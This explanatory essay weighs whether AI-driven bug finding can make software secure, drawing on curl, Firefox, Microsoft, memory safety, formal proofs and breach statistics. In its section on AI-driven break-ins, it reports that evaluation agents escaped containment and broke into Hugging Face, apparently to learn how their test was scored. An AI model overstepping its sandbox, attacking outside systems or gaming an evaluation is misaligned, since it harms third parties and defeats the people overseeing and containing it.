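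Independent discovery is probably much more common now. Three groups found the cause of PHP's critical flaw within two weeks of each other, and Stenberg says duplicate reports are a regular problem at curl because more than one person runs the same tools. The PHP case alone is not enough to replace RAND's rate with a new one. A higher *p* strengthens the case for reporting flaws and favours the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But AI also raises *C*<sub>public</sub>, because models can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, while many users wait months to install it. Rescorla's conclusion now looks wrong for software that updates itself quickly, but it may still be right for software that almost nobody updates.

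### Signs of slowing in 2026

In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (April 2026) proposed two ways to tell whether AI tools were close to finding every bug. If they were, vulnerability reports should increasingly concern newly written code, because the old flaws would be gone, and the number of bug fixes should fall.

Neither had clearly happened by the autumn. In May, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the rate of 2024 and twice that of 2025, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In an October talk, Stenberg said that new findings tended to be less serious, as one would expect if people were finding the worst flaws first. But the next release, eight days later, fixed a high-severity flaw. The December release was due to include slightly fewer vulnerability records than October's, but curl's tighter definition of a vulnerability lowers the count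 without making the code safer. Stenberg expects reports to increase further before they eventually slow down.

Microsoft's monthly updates do not show a slowdown either. WeLiveSecurity counts 169 CVE records in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Only 208 of June's records were for Microsoft's own flaws, so the jump partly reflects what the totals include.

The most optimistic forecasts are about Firefox. Steve Gibson, a security commentator, argued on the podcast network TWiT that Mozilla was clearing a backlog of old flaws, and that later scans of the same code would find far fewer and eventually almost none. TechRadar reports that Mozilla has said zero-days are numbered. Galois says Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and considers this a reason for alarm.

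A single large count of flaws may mean either that most of them are gone or that there were far more than anyone thought. To tell the difference, Mozilla could run the same model with the same instructions and budget on each new release. If it found fewer old flaws each time, there would be fewer left for that model to find. A second series of scans with the newest model would show how many flaws the first model missed. If the two series are combined, better tools can keep the totals rising even as flaws run out, as the Arizona State team's rising totals illustrate.

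Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, and each month its maintainers remove a fifth of those remaining while programmers add ten new ones. The total falls quickly at first, then levels off at 50, because a fifth of 50 is ten. If AI lets the programmers write twice as much code with the same number of mistakes per line, the total levels off at 100. If an AI agent then catches half of the new mistakes before release, the total returns to 50.

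AI-written code could therefore leave software with more flaws even if AI makes no more mistakes per line than people do. Faulty repairs add to the problem. WeLiveSecurity argues that developers can use the same AI models to check software before releasing it. If they do, the number of flaws depends mostly on how thorough those checks are, and much less on how many old flaws people find.

### Searching for flaws or ruling them out

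Some specialists think maintainers cannot beat attackers by searching for flaws, however good the tools become. Galois, which develops verification tools, argues that defenders will lose a race to find flaws with AI models and should prove that critical software is correct. Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, points out that security engineers do not know how many undiscovered flaws their code contains, and tend to assume that flaws will keep turning up at the same rate as before. Gaynor works for Anthropic, whose models produce many of the flaw reports. Catanzaro (2026), in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, argues for safer languages from experience with GNOME, a Linux desktop written mostly in unsafe ones. Catanzaro thinks that even experienced developers find it too hard to write secure code in unsafe languages.

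Memory-safety flaws usually make up around 70% of the vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs, so suppose they account for 70 of the 100 flaws in the earlier example. If the maintainers rule out the whole class, 30 flaws remain. If they also search for those 30 and remove each with a probability of 0.95, the chance that none remains is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%, compared with 0.6% from searching alone.

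The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of prevention. Rewriting a program in a safer language can introduce new logic flaws, as happened with Ubuntu's replacement for the GNU tools, and unsafe blocks can still contain memory-safety flaws. Galois's description of a completed proof as "the last patch you need" is too strong, because a proof covers only the properties somebody specified and depends on its trusted base. zkSecurity therefore holds that auditors should also try to break a proof's specification and assumptions.

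Maintainers can start searching for bugs today in the code people already use. Rewriting or verifying a large program takes much longer, and attackers can search it for bugs in the meantime. Aas supports safer languages but recommends auditing all existing code with AI first.

But Aas expects projects to keep moving to languages such as Rust for several reasons. Some will have more bugs reported than they can fix one at a time. Language models also work better in languages with stricter rules, and they make old code easier to translate. It seems sensible to search old code for bugs now, write new code in safer languages, and save proofs for small, critical components such as encryption.

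### How AI-driven break-ins have happened

Better code helps only against attacks that exploit flaws in it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Claude did most of the work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. It looked for vulnerabilities in the targets' systems and wrote code to exploit them, then collected passwords and used them to get further into the systems. Fixing the vulnerabilities might have stopped some of the intrusions at the start.

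In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was unusual because no person had ordered it. The evaluator METR found in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so OpenAI's containment failed before Hugging Face's defences did, and flawless code at Hugging Face would not have prevented that first failure.

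Other cases vary in how much AI did and how far the attackers got. Galois mentions that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempt to break into the water system serving Monterrey, Mexico. Healey cites a ransomware attack that researchers describe as the first in which an AI system ran the whole extortion. In the incidents the NCSC described in autumn 2026, attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses.

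The cryptocurrency thefts involved both flawed code and faulty configuration. In June 2026, thieves twice took about $2.2 million from Aztec Connect, a service its developers had already retired, through two different mistakes in its code. In two other cases, attackers got in because developers had not properly completed a cryptographic set-up. One group used this mistake to rescue about $1.5 million for its owners, and another attacker took a small sum. zkSecurity says a very simple prompt detects the set-up mistake immediately, even though human auditors often leave it out of their reviews, but does not show that AI found the mistake in either case.

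Cases like these become public because they are new or dramatic, so they cannot show how most break-ins begin. Verizon's study of data breaches is better evidence. In that study, 31% of breaches started with an exploited vulnerability, so flawless software could have prevented at most about that share.

The real reduction would probably be smaller, because some of the attackers would find another way in. If half of them did, 100 breaches would become about 85. AI also makes other ways in easier to use. Healey cites a report that AI-written phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or access, now work better than those written by human security testers.

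Healey argues that vulnerabilities matter most to attackers who hit many targets at once, such as ransomware gangs, while spies who want to stay inside one organisation for months depend more on deception. Flawless code would therefore do more against mass attacks than against long-term spying.

### Measuring whether hardening prevents break-ins

The history of Windows gives some reason to think that better software can reduce break-ins. In January 2003 SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself), infected nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet in under ten minutes. Healey, who helped an investment bank recover from it, cites an estimate that such worms cost more than $250 billion between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. Under pressure from customers and governments, Microsoft had 8,500 employees spend two months improving security instead of working on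 new Windows features. Such worms later became a much smaller part of the security problem.

But companies were also adding firewalls and monitoring in those years, and professional criminals and spies, who prefer to stay hidden, were becoming more active, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to better code. The same problem affects any comparison of break-ins before and after a security project. Schneier's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* explains that Healey and Tarang Jain have proposed tracking trends in threats, vulnerabilities and consequences across the whole internet. Their framework could show whether defenders are doing better overall, but the trends alone would not show the cause.

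A convincing study would compare similar organisations over the same period. For example, a company that sells a file server to many thousands of businesses could give a hardened version to randomly chosen customers first and to the rest a year later. Investigators who did not know which version each customer had would count successful break-ins in both groups during that year.

Researchers comparing a group that uses a hardened file server with one that uses the old version would need to count break-ins by every route. Counting only those through the file server would miss attackers who gave up on it and stole a password. The researchers would also need to monitor both groups in the same way. Hardened software often stops running and leaves a record when an attack fails, so staff might notice more attacks and wrongly conclude that the new version was less safe.

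The study would have to be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of customers suffer a break-in each year, 31% of those break-ins start with a flaw in the file server, and hardening prevents half of those. The yearly rate would fall from 2% to 1.69%. The company would need about 30,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Counting only break-ins through the server would reduce this to about 7,500, but would no longer show whether customers were safer overall.

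Few companies have that many customers whose break-ins they can investigate. Cloud providers and makers of widely used business software are the most likely to, and many already release updates in stages. If they chose at random which customers got an update first, and tracked later break-ins, the update could provide much of this evidence.
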